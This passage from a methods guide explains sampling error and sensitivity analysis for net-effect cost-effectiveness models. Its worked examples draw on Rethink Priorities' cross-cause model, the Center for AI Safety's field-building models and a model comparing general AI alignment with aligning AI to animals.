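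The gain is even bigger for the sign of the mean. If the two parts are independent, as the model assumes, the value of the future multiplies everything by a positive number, so the sign depends entirely on the first part. If backfires are also as large as successes, then with the reported defaults the average project achieves 2.7% × (70% − 30%), or about 1.1% of a full success. One line of arithmetic is therefore enough to show that the mean is positive, while the full simulation needed billions of samples.

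### Objections to the defaults

Much of the discussion under Rethink Priorities' post was about the default values. NunoSempere, a forecaster, thought the estimates for AI projects were far too low and found it hard to believe that more than $8 billion would buy only about a 3% chance of having an effect. Shiller replied that money alone may not solve the problem, because alignment could be so hard that no sum is enough, or so easy that someone will solve it anyway. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, there is still the political task of getting developers to adopt the solution.

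Shiller conceded that a higher chance of having an effect, together with a lower chance that the effect is good, would also be plausible, because billions of dollars are likely to have some effect, good or bad. This concession matters more for the sign of the result than the original objection. Raising the chance of any effect increases the size of the result without changing its sign, but lowering the share of good effects below the break-even point of 50% makes the result negative. For example, a project with a 20% chance of an effect achieves on average +2% of a full success if 55% of effects are good, and −2% if 45% are.

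The size of a backfire is just as important. By one user's account of the defaults, a backfire raises the risk by only 30% as much as a success lowers it. The break-even share then falls to 23%, well below the 70% default. Smaller backfires also make a run's most extreme draw less likely to be negative. If every backfire is 30% as likely to change the outcome as a success, about 11% of the draws that change the outcome are negative, so roughly one run in nine should have a negative mean.

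Others objected to the 1,000-year time horizon. One commenter considered it far too short for someone who cares about the whole future and several times too long for someone who doesn't. A member of the team admitted that it was a compromise between colleagues who disagreed. Zach Stein-Perlman feared that the model would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20, because surviving the dangerous period might be worth as much as 10^70 happy lives. Vasco Grilo replied that a population of today's size would reach 10^70 lives only if the risk of extinction fell to about 10^−60 per century, and doubted that anyone could be confident of that. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* supports the cutoff, on the grounds that the effects of projects that people can measure fade within years or decades.

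The dispute over the horizon matters a lot for comparing AI safety with malaria nets. For whether safety work helps or harms, the horizon mostly affects how hard the answer is to compute. A longer future doesn't change the sign of the true mean, as long as it multiplies successes and backfires equally, but it makes the sampling error enormous.

Using the defaults, one user reported 1,611 healthy years per $1,000 for the large AI project and 1,558 for a small project to prevent natural disasters, and concluded that the defaults deserved very little trust. The user warned that the figures changed from run to run but thought they had the right order of magnitude. Another user got 154 for the same AI project, about a tenth as much. Sampling error could explain that gap, but so could a change to the defaults between the two runs.

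Shiller agreed that people should put very little trust in the defaults. The team had wanted to provide fairly authoritative numbers but could not agree on them, so it disowned the defaults. He defended the result for natural disasters, arguing that over 1,000 years much of the value comes from preventing catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction.

The commenter calebp thought Rethink Priorities underestimated how many users would keep the defaults, and suggested paying researchers to propose and justify better ones. Shiller called this fair and raised the possibility of several sets of defaults that users could switch between. That seems the most useful suggestion in the exchange, because comparing two opposed sets would immediately show whether the sign depends on the choice of defaults, which a single compromise set can't show.

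calebp also suspected that the model confuses existential risk with extinction risk. Shiller answered that it covers extinction and smaller catastrophes, but no outcomes that are as bad as extinction without killing everyone. Anyone who borrows its figures for a net-effect model therefore has to add such outcomes, for example a permanent dictatorship.

### What changed afterwards

In the same comments, a team member promised an update that would let users choose the number of samples, up to billions. Another commenter asked why the model needed random draws at all, since the result looked like a product of a few distributions that one could calculate directly. Shiller replied that direct methods work until someone adds a feature they can't handle, such as several periods with different extinction risks, and then fail completely. The team was still adding direct calculations where it could.

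Michael Dickens, a contractor who helped build the model, had already had the same idea. The team lacked the time, so he wrote exact and numerical methods in his spare time as an extension of Squigglepy. The exact simplifications were fairly easy, but numerical integration was much harder because code that accepts any distribution has to handle many special cases. He had not connected the extension to the model, where most of the code assumes that every distribution is a list of random samples.

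By May 2026 Rethink Priorities was using a different model, built to divide donations in its new Cross-Cause Fund. For each charitable fund, the model estimates the impact in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then multiplies each period's impact by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds the results. The weights come from 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and factual assumptions.

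This makes the old argument about the time horizon explicit without settling it. Rethink Priorities confirmed, in reply to a question, that the result can depend on whether the last period gets a weight of zero or slightly more. If the far future holds a million times as much value as the next 500 years, a weight of 0.001 still makes it count a thousand times as much. Rethink Priorities limits this effect by including worldviews that give the far future no weight, so that no single assumption determines the whole allocation.

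### Checking a simulation

A modeller can catch most sampling problems in about an hour. The easiest check is to rerun the model with new random draws. Most software generates its draws from a starting number called a seed, so reusing a seed reproduces the result and changing it gives a fresh sample. If ten seeds produce both positive and negative means, the simulation has not determined the sign, and the modeller should increase the number of draws before debating anything else.

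Ten runs of 1,000 draws, each with a different seed, can agree quite well and all be too optimistic, so agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. With the wide range for r and no caps, leaving out harm draws rarer than one in 1,000 lowers the mean harm from 5.6 to 4.1 points. A run of 1,000 draws will often contain none of these rare draws, so most runs underestimate the mean harm.

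The standard error measures the typical sampling error of a mean. It is the standard deviation of the draws divided by the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The true mean should lie within two standard errors of the simulated mean about 95% of the time. *Discussion*, part of the documentation for the statistics package mogp-emulator, uses such a confidence interval to judge whether a sample is large enough, and notes that the formula requires independent draws. Ordinary Monte Carlo draws are independent, but those from some more advanced methods are not.

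For the running example the exact standard errors are:

| Version | Mean net effect | 1,000 draws | 5,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | +0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wide r | −2.98 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Original ranges, capped at 100 | +1.00 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Wide r, capped at 100 | −0.79 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.013 |

Guesstimate describes its fixed 5,000 samples as enough for most estimates. They are enough for the first row and both capped versions, but not for the wide range without caps, where the mean is less than two standard errors from zero. Squiggle's default of 1,000 samples is too low for three of the four rows. Capping the wide version cuts the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 90. The probability that the programme helped is much easier to estimate, and with 5,000 samples its standard error is under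 one percentage point in every row.

A simulation's estimated standard error depends only on the draws in that run, and with very wide ranges the estimate is usually too low. In the uncapped wide version, half of the variance comes from harm draws of more than 65,000 points, which occur once in 3.4 million draws. If a run of 5,000 draws contains nothing rarer than a one-in-5,000 draw, its estimated standard error will be about 0.5, when the true figure is 1.8.

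It therefore helps to sort the draws and look at the largest ones. In the wide version, the largest harm among 5,000 draws is typically around 2,200 points. A harm that large is impossible, yet that single draw moves the mean by 0.44 points. If deleting the ten most extreme draws changes the sign of the mean, the modeller should decide whether those draws make sense before reporting it. Charts rarely help with this. Rethink Priorities found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could still account for a large share of the expected value, even for fairly ordinary projects.

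Simple comparisons between outputs can expose programming errors too. One user of the Rethink Priorities model noticed that cash transfers had a median cost of $1.54 per healthy year, while 90% of simulations fell between $406 and $889. A median can't lie outside the 90% interval, and Shiller concluded that the page was probably showing a different quantity under the wrong label. A mean can lie outside the interval without any error, but for a lognormal this requires σ above 3.29, where the interval stretches from less than about 1/220 of the median to more than about 220 times the median.

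When comparing two versions of a model, the modeller should use the same random draws for both. For example, raising r by 10% in the original version lowers the mean net effect by 0.18 points. Two separate runs of 5,000 draws would estimate this change with a standard error of 0.29, which is larger than the change. With shared draws, the standard error is 0.018. EdoArad, commenting on the Rethink Priorities model, pointed out that the model makes new draws of everything for each project, so users can compare the projects' totals but can't compare the projects draw by draw.

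The best protection is to calculate exactly whatever allows it. The mean of a difference is always the difference of the means, so the benefit and the harm need no joint simulation to find the mean net effect, and the means of independent inputs simply multiply. Even a capped lognormal has a short formula, where K is the cap and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations:

```
z = ln(K ÷ median) ÷ σ
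capped mean = mean × Φ(z − σ) + K × (1 − Φ(z))
```

For the wide harm, with a cap of 100, z is 2.40 and the capped mean is 5.65 × 0.461 + 100 × 0.0082 = 3.4 points. Subtracting this from the capped benefit of 2.6 gives the −0.8 reported earlier.

Squiggle does some of this automatically, because it uses exact and numerical methods for certain calculations as well as random draws. QURI still warned early users to expect mathematical bugs and to check critical numbers with other software. If a model has no exact solution, the modeller can temporarily replace the difficult parts with fixed numbers, then solve the simplified version both by formula and by simulation. If the two results differ by more than a few standard errors, either the code is wrong or the ranges are too wide for the number of draws.

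## Running a sensitivity analysis and reading the result

A simulation can give the same answer with every random seed and still depend on a doubtful range for one input. Sensitivity analysis measures how the result changes when the inputs change. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is, and complain that most scientists confuse the two.

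Most standard methods rank inputs by how much they change the size of the result. When the net effect is near zero, the modeller mainly wants to know which inputs can change its sign, and ranking them by that can give quite a different order. The methods below range from simple arithmetic to thousands of model runs. They all use the simulated version of the running example, in which N is fixed at 1,000 and q, m and r have ranges of ten times either way around 0.001 points, 0.25 years and 1 point, respectively.

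### Break-even points and ranges

Break-even analysis compares the distance between each input's best guess and its break-even point with that input's range. Here each input has to change by a factor of four to reach its break-even point when the others are held at their medians.

| Input | Break-even point | 90% interval | Probability of being past break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.00025 points | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 16% |
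| m | 1 year | 0.025 to 2.5 | 16% |
| r | 4 points | 0.1 to 10 | 16% |
| r, wide range | 4 points | 0.033 to 30 | 25% |

The last column is ln(4) divided by the input's σ. For the first three rows this is 0.99 standard deviations, and 16% of a bell curve lies further out than that on one side.

The probabilities of flipping the sign are less even under the narrower ranges chosen earlier from published judgements. The margin is a factor of 3.5, and the probabilities are 18% for q, 10% for m and 11% for r. Uncertainty about what researchers achieve is more likely to flip the sign than uncertainty about timing because the range for q is wider.

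These percentages understate the total risk of a negative result because each is calculated with the other two inputs fixed at their medians. When all three vary, 28% of draws are negative.

The mean net effect has a smaller margin. The mean benefit is 2.66 points and the mean harm is 1.77, so multiplying both ends of the range for r by 1.5 brings the mean net effect to zero. A modeller who ranks programmes by expected value should report this factor of 1.5 alongside the factor of four.

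### Changing one input at a time

The most common kind of sensitivity analysis moves one input to the bottom and then the top of its range while the others stay at their central values. The running example gives:

| Input | Net effect at the low end | Net effect at the high end | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | −0.15 | +9.75 | 9.9 |
| m | +0.98 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| r | +0.98 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
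| r, wide range | +0.99 | −6.5 | 7.5 |

A tornado chart draws each row as a horizontal bar, sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. A vertical line marks the central result, here +0.75 points. To show whether the sign changes, the chart also needs a line at zero.

With the original ranges, q has the longest bar, but nearly all of it is on the positive side. The bars for m and r are a quarter as long but reach ten times as far below zero, because the benefit can't fall below zero, while neither the benefit nor the cost has an upper limit. If the chart instead shows the ratio of benefit to cost on a logarithmic scale, all three bars run from 0.4 to 40.

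Even when a bar stays on one side of zero, the sign of the net effect can still flip, because errors in several inputs multiply. Halving q and doubling both m and r brings the net effect to −0.5 points, although each change by itself leaves it positive.

Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric argument for this, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Changing one input at a time reaches the centres of the cube's faces but never its corners, so every tested point lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the share falls to 0.25%, which leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored.

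Volume understates the share of draws that fall inside the sphere when central values are more likely than extreme ones. If the ten inputs were lognormal and the box covered their 90% intervals, about 1.2% of draws would fall inside the sphere on a logarithmic scale. That is about five times the 0.25% calculated from volume, but still very little.

Saltelli and colleagues give some understandable reasons why modellers keep changing one input at a time. Any change in the result must come from that input, modellers feel comfortable near their central case, and changing many inputs at once is more likely to make a model crash. The last reason is an argument for changing many inputs at once, since crashes expose errors.

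The same procedure can test the mean. In the version with the wide range for r, the mean net effect is −2.98 points. Replacing r's range with its median changes the mean to +2.0. Doing the same for m alone gives +0.5, and for q alone −4.6. The mean is therefore negative only when both m and r have wide ranges.

### A grid for time lost and risk per lost year

A two-way grid recalculates the net effect for combinations of two inputs. Time lost (m) and risk per lost year (r) are a natural choice because the model multiplies them together and people disagree about both. With the benefit fixed at 1 point, the net effect is 1 − m × r. Negative results are in bold.

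| Years lost (m) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | +1.00 | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.08 | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.92 | +0.76 | +0.20 | **−1.4** |
| 0.25 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.75 | +0.25 | **−1.5** | **−6.5** |
| 0.8 | +0.92 | +0.76 | +0.20 | **−1.4** | **−7.0** | **−23** |
| 2.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 | **−1.5** | **−6.5** | **−24** | **−74** |

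The sign changes where m × r = 1. At the earlier estimate of 12 days lost, the programme does net harm only if a lost year adds more than 30 points. At four months lost, the threshold is 3 points.

The grid can show whether a disagreement affects the sign of the result. If one person estimates the time lost to the programme at 0.08 years and another at 0.8, they agree on the sign if both put r at 0.3, but disagree if both put it at 3. In the first case, they don't need to settle the time lost to decide whether the programme helped.

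Counting bold cells is a poor way to estimate a probability because the cells aren't equally likely. With the original ranges, only one draw in 400 has both m and r at or above their values in the bottom cell of the r = 10 column. A calculation that accounts for the unequal likelihoods, with q fixed, gives a 24% chance of a negative result.

Changing the third input moves the whole boundary between positive and negative cells. Of the 25 cells with r between 0.1 and 10, six are negative when q is 0.001, compared with 15 when q is 0.0001 and one when q is 0.01. A single grid can hide this effect, so it helps to print grids for a low, a middle and a high benefit.

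### Scatter plots and R-squared

Once a simulation has stored thousands of draws, the modeller can check which inputs correlate with the result. In Guesstimate's *Analysis Mode*, the user opens the settings of the result's cell and selects the sensitivity view. Every related cell then shows a small scatter plot of its samples against those of the result. In Guesstimate's example, an estimate of the number of piano tuners in Boston ranges from 190 to 2,400. The share of single people who own pianos has the highest correlation with the result, so it is the input to refine first.

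R-squared, the square of the correlation, is the share of the result's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that a straight line through the scatter plot accounts for. In the running example, the exact values are 22% for q and 10% each for m and r, which add up to only 41%. Most of the rest comes from m and r acting together, because a high r does great damage only if m is also high, and separate straight lines can't capture that.

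*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) reports a rule of thumb that a linear regression should account for at least 70% of the variance before anyone uses it to rank the inputs. In the running example, the regression accounts for much less.

Rare draws also make the exact values hard to obtain by simulation. Half the variance in the harm comes from draws that occur once in 26,000. The values Guesstimate displays therefore jump between refreshes, and most runs overstate the share of q.

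Using the logarithm of benefit ÷ harm as the result solves both problems. This logarithm is positive exactly when the net effect is positive, and each input adds to it or subtracts from it. R-squared is then 33% for each of the three inputs, with a standard error of about one percentage point in a run of 5,000.

### An input that explained three-quarters of the variance

*Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (Šimčikas, 2019) shows what such a display can reveal. It estimates the effect of campaigns that persuade companies to buy from farms with better conditions for hens and meat chickens. One input is the average number of years for which a company's promise makes a difference. Šimčikas gave it a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 4 to 36 years and a mean of 15.

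A reader, Nix_Goldowsky-Dill, commented on 22 July 2019 that Guesstimate's sensitivity view showed an R-squared of about 0.75 for this input. The figure changed on every refresh but stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. As a rough check, if the result is proportional to the input and both are approximately lognormal, the input's share of the variance on the logarithmic scale is (ln(36 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(120 ÷ 9))², or 72%, which is within that range.

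The reader then replaced the input with other people's values:

| Source of the value | Years of impact | Chicken-years affected per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas | 4 to 36 | 9 to 120 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 1.6 to 13 | 4.2 to 43, mean 16 |
| Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy | exactly 5 | 7.5 to 24, mean 14 |

Fixing the years of impact at five removed about 80% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, close to the reduction expected from R-squared. It also cut the mean estimate by roughly two-thirds, since five years of impact gives 14 chicken-years and Šimčikas's mean of 15 years would give about 42.

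In every version, however, the campaigns affected several chicken-years per dollar. The reader had asked for more research into the number of years, which was the right request for narrowing the estimate. Šimčikas replied the next day that he didn't know what decisions depended on whether the answer was 7.5 to 24 or 9 to 120, and that he thought it would be more useful to research indirect effects, which the model left out. His argument was the better one for deciding whether to fund the campaigns at all.

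A later debate over animal welfare and global health had the same pattern. titotal (2024), in *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, noted that animal welfare work was more cost-effective in most estimates, though how much more varied widely. Large variance is less of a problem for a decision when nearly all of the range favors the same option.

### Sobol indices

Variance decomposition divides the variance of the result among the inputs and their combinations. The usual measures are Sobol indices, and each input has two that matter in practice:

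```
first-order index of X = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)
total index of X       = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)
```

Y is the model's result, and E[Y | X] is its average when X is fixed and the other inputs vary. The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if someone learned the value of X. The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X.

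The average net effect at a given risk per lost year, r, is 2.66 − 0.67 × r, since the mean of m is 0.67 years. This average has a variance of 19.2, compared with 198 for the net effect itself, so the first-order index of r is 10%. If q and m are known, the remaining variance averages 136, so the total index is 69%. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes the gap between the two indices as the input's interactions with the others. The gap here is 59 percentage points, all because r multiplies m. The total indices of r and m both include this interaction, which is why total indices can add up to more than 100%.

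The definition uses the expected change in variance because the actual change depends on the value learned. Learning that r is 1 would cut the variance from 198 to 46, but learning that r is 10 would raise it to 313, because each uncertain month of lost time would then be worth much more.

Few models allow such exact calculations, so modellers estimate the indices by simulation:

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, A and B, with one row per draw.
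2. For each input, copy table A and replace that input's column with the one from B.
3. Run the model on A, on B and on every copy.
4. For the first-order index of r, take the covariance between the results from B and those from the copy made for r, which have only r in common. Divide it by the variance of the result.
5. For the total index of r, compare A with the same copy, which differ only in r. Take half of the average squared difference and divide it by the variance.

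With K inputs, this takes K + 2 sets of runs. Newman and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, up to 1,000 × (K + 2) runs, or 5,000 for the running example. That is enough for the logarithm of benefit ÷ harm but much too few for the net effect, because rare draws of the net effect are enormous.

On the logarithmic scale, the output is a sum with a separate term for each input. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states that the two indices are equal exactly when a model has this form. Each of q, m and r accounts for a third of the variance. When the range for r is widened to a factor of thirty either way, r accounts for 52%, and q and m for 24% each.

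### Why variance is a poor guide to the sign

An input can account for most of the variance in a result without affecting its sign. For example, a model might multiply the net effect by V, the value of the future per point. The net effect is +1 point with 90% probability and −0.5 points with 10%. V is independent of the net effect, and is 1 unit with 99% probability and 10,000 units with 1%.

V has a first-order index of 78%, and the net effect in points has an index of 0.2%. But the sign of the result depends entirely on the net effect. V can't change it, and neither can the value of the future in Rethink Priorities' model. A modeller who followed the ranking would spend months on the long-term future without learning anything about the sign.

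The solution is to decompose the variance of an indicator that is 1 when the net effect is negative and 0 otherwise. Engineers do this to find which inputs push a structure or machine past its safety limit, and they call the measures target Sobol indices. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. In the example with V, the target index is 0% for V and 100% for the net effect in points.

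For the running example, the indices for the size and the sign of the net effect are:

| Range for r | Input | Size, first-order | Size, total | Sign, first-order | Sign, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | q | 22% | 22% | 20% | 55% |
| 0.1 to 10 | m | 10% | 69% | 20% | 55% |
| 0.1 to 10 | r | 10% | 69% | 20% | 55% |
| 0.033 to 30 | q | 0.3% | 0.3% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.033 to 30 | m | 1% | 86% | 14% | 46% |
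| 0.033 to 30 | r | 14% | 99% | 34% | 70% |

With the wide range, q seems almost irrelevant to the size of the net effect, since fixing it would remove 0.3% of the variance. But q matters exactly as much as time lost for the sign. The variance of the size comes mostly from draws in which the harm is hundreds or thousands of points, and in those draws the sign is the same whether the researchers removed 1 point or 5.

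Most of those draws are impossible. Capping the benefit and the harm at 100 points raises q's share of the variance from 0.3% to 18%, but changes the sign of almost none of the draws. Anyone who reports Sobol indices for the size of the net effect should therefore also report the cap.

The sensitivity indices for the sign show interactions between inputs, even though the inputs are additive on the logarithmic scale. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) finds the same in a linear model and attributes it to analyzing whether the output crosses a threshold instead of analyzing the output's value. A high r may have no effect on the sign when m is low but determine it when m is moderate. In the running example with the original ranges, about 40% of the variance in the sign comes from such interactions, so no single input can determine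 the sign on its own.

A rougher version, which needs no special software, compares each input's typical value in the negative draws with its typical value overall. In the running example, the geometric mean of r is 2.6 points in the negative draws and 1 overall, m is 0.66 years compared with 0.25, and q is 0.00038 points compared with 0.001. All three shift by the same factor of about 2.6, which matches their equal indices. An input like V would not shift.

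Engineers often need elaborate sampling methods because the failures they study are rare. By Monteiro and colleagues' rule, estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% takes about 100 million ordinary draws. Ordinary sampling is enough for a net-effect model in which 28% of draws are negative.

Target indices measure how inputs affect the sign of individual draws. The sign of the mean can flip while the probability of a positive draw hardly changes, so break-even factors for the mean and the test of replacing ranges with medians work better for studying the mean's sign.

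### Common errors

Setting a range too narrow hides an input's influence in every method. If the modeller enters 0.5 to 2 for risk per lost year (r), its bar in the tornado chart runs from +0.88 to +0.5, well above zero, and its share of the logarithmic variance falls from 33% to 4%. The model then appears insensitive to r because the modeller assumed r was nearly known. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may also do this deliberately, adjusting input ranges until the result looks presentable. Clients rarely want to hear that large losses are possible as well as large gains, which an honest analysis may show.

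Newman and colleagues found the choice of ranges critical in their work on river and crop models. They describe a remedy called a sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller collects ranges from the literature, draws from them at random and repeats the whole analysis for each draw. They judged that the literature had too few ranges to try this on their own models. Published ranges are also scarce for net-effect models, but a modeller can at least run the analysis with two or three ranges that different people would defend.

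Most tornado charts that look reassuring do so because they wrongly ignore joint changes in the inputs. The modeller should calculate at least one case in which every input is moderately unfavourable.

Sampling noise can look like sensitivity. The animal welfare figure moved by ten percentage points between refreshes, but the input was so far ahead of the others that the ranking didn't change. The running example is a stricter test because m and r have equally wide ranges and enter the model in the same way, so any difference between them in the results is noise. If a ranking changes from one seed to the next, the modeller should report a tie.

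The last error is to treat one person's ranges as the spread of expert opinion. Šimčikas asked several people who worked on the chicken campaigns about his range of 4 to 36 years, and they found it reasonable, but he suspected they would have said the same of many other ranges. Only one person gave a range without first seeing his, and it was 40 to 100 years, which doesn't overlap with his. Šimčikas added that he would probably have chosen higher values if he hadn't seen earlier estimates and hadn't wanted to convince sceptics.

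An R-squared of 0.75 therefore described one author's uncertainty and left out most of the disagreement between people. To include that disagreement, a modeller can first draw a person at random and then a value from that person's range. Suppose two people each give a range for risk per lost year that extends a factor of three either way, one centred on 0.3 points and the other on 10. On the logarithmic scale, 87% of the combined variance comes from the difference between the two people and only 13% from the uncertainty within each person's range. Their answers are worth collecting before either has seen the other's.

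## Testing the structure: missing terms and correlated parameters

A missing term is like an input fixed at zero, so every method of sensitivity analysis gives it an influence of zero. If a modeller leaves the harm out of the running example, only the benefit, N × q, remains. All draws of q are positive, so the simulation gives a 100% chance that the programme helped, however wide the range of q. When the harm is included, 28% of the simulated results are negative.

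### Whether the model can return a negative answer

A quick way to test a model's structure is to look for a combination of inputs that makes the result negative, using the worst values the definitions allow, even if they lie outside the chosen ranges. If no combination does, the model assumes that the programme doesn't do harm, and running it provides no evidence on that question. The career-impact table discussed earlier fails this test.

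*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model whose structure allows regulation to either raise or lower safety. A regulator sets minimum safety levels, a company builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm decides whether to adapt it for a particular use. Weak rules that apply only to the specialist can lower the safety of the final product, while stronger and better-placed rules can raise both safety and performance. Both results are possible because the companies choose how to respond to the rules. If the model treated regulation as a fixed addition to safety, it could not show regulation making the product less safe.

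### The Center for AI Safety's field-building models

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published models of seven programmes for students and professionals. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. This scientist is at peak productivity and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them).

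Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and a PhD student's or engineer's a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as robustness research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the formula:

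```
QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability ×
    ∫ labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × P(still in AI) dt

benefit = QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it
```

The integral covers 60 years. In a simplified example, a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 researchers a 1% chance of working on robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each participant adds 0.6 QARYs over a career, so the programme adds 60 QARYs.

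The main results, including those from *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, are:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
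| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison, funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The scientist in the last row adds 84 QARYs in one year because CAIS assumes they have ten times the average ability and work on a topic with ten times the relevance, then discounts slightly for time and productivity. CAIS calls the results a starting point for discussion, and most of the inputs are quick guesses.

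The models can return a negative benefit, but only if participants do less useful research than they would have otherwise. For example, CAIS assumes that the prize contest shifts 2% of most contenders' later research towards trojans, which raises the average relevance of that research from 5.05 to 5.15. If the contest instead shifted 2% of their research to irrelevant topics, the average would fall to 4.95, and the lasting effect would be negative.

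The models don't account for the possibility that a programme speeds up AI development. Every factor in the formula describes the participant's own research, and CAIS gives topics of limited relevance to safety a value of zero. A participant who starts a lab and brings advanced AI forward by a year therefore counts the same as one who spends a career on an irrelevant topic. The arrival date affects the results only through the time discount, which CAIS says should be higher if advanced AI is close. But the models use the same discount with and without the programme, so they can't represent the programme changing that date.

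CAIS knew about this kind of harm. Dan Hendrycks, who gave the modellers high-level guidance, had co-written *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The paper warns that safety work can hasten the risks from AI and asks researchers to report its effects on general capabilities alongside its safety benefits, but the field-building models include only the safety benefits.

A modeller can add the missing term, the research time lost if a programme brings AI forward, in the same units. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole field produces 3,000 QARYs a year and that extra time before AI arrives has no other use. The workshop's 360 QARYs then equal 44 days of the field's work, so the workshop does net harm if it brings AI forward by more than 44 days. The student group's break-even point is six days. If the lost time falls eight years from now, CAIS's discount makes it count about a sixth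 as much, and the break-even points rise to nearly nine months for the workshop and five weeks for the student group.

### What the discount-rate test can and cannot change

CAIS tested its models quite thoroughly. By default, research done a year later is worth 20% less, because early work in a young subfield can attract others and shape its direction. Someone who thinks that useful safety research requires more advanced AI systems might instead value research done a year later at 20% more. Over eight years, roughly the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD, the two views diverge a lot:

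```
20% less each year:   1 ÷ 0.8^8 = 6 research years
20% more each year:   1 ÷ 1.2^8 = 0.23 research years
```

Each figure is how many research years eight years from now are worth one research year today. Relative to current research, later research is about 26 times as valuable on the second view as on the first.

The discount rate can change the rankings of programmes that produce research at different times. The three professional programmes stay in the same order at every discount rate because all three affect research immediately. The student group, which includes PhD students who will soon produce research, ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. Undergraduate stipends become the best option at very low rates, although the NeurIPS social is about 85 times as cost-effective by default.

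Varying the parameters in these tests doesn't turn a programme's estimated benefit into harm. If a programme doesn't make its participants' research less useful in any year, changing the weight on each year can't make the total negative. If labour costs rise enough to leave the NeurIPS social with no money for participants, its benefit only falls to zero. CAIS found that plausible views on the relevance of different topics could change a programme's impact more than a thousandfold. These tests help in choosing between programmes, but they can't show whether a programme does harm by hastening AI.

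The same pattern appears as CAIS builds up its models. It starts with costs and participant numbers, then adds career prospects, then ability and relevance, then productivity and discounting. These steps move the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 560 to 2,600 to 18,000 and then down to 340 QARYs per $1 million. Yet the four student programmes keep the same order at every step, and so do the three professional ones. Adding terms to a model is therefore a weak test of its structure if none of them can represent harm.

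### A ranking that reverses

Michael Dickens, who wrote the exact methods for Rethink Priorities' model, published a model in 2026 comparing two ways of helping animals. General alignment work makes it possible to give a superintelligent AI any goal safely, while alignment to animals tries to ensure that such an AI also cares about animal welfare. Dickens had Squiggle AI draft the code from an outline, then corrected it and set all the inputs himself.

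In the model, alignment to animals matters only if someone solves general alignment (a 12% chance) and the resulting AI wouldn't be good for animals anyway (a 30% chance). But the problem is probably 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve than general alignment, and almost nobody has spent money on it. Early spending also attracts more people and money, so the model multiplies its value by 1 to 10. General alignment gets no multiplier because it is already well known.

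By default, alignment to animals does 2.7 times as much for animals per dollar as general alignment, with a 90% interval of 0.34 to 7.9. When Dickens sets the field-building multiplier to exactly 1, general alignment becomes 1.5 times as effective.

A lognormal field-building multiplier with a 90% interval of 1 to 10 has a mean of about 4. Replacing it with 1 therefore divides the ratio between the two options by about 4, from 2.7 to about 1/1.5. The options break even when the multiplier averages 1.5. Dickens chose the range by intuition and considers it plausible that field-building has almost no effect or a very large one.

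The reversal changes the ranking of the two options but not the sign of either, since both help animals before and after the change. A donor who picks the wrong one does less good than they could, but does no harm. In a net-effect model, a donor who gets the sign wrong pays for work that raises existential risk.

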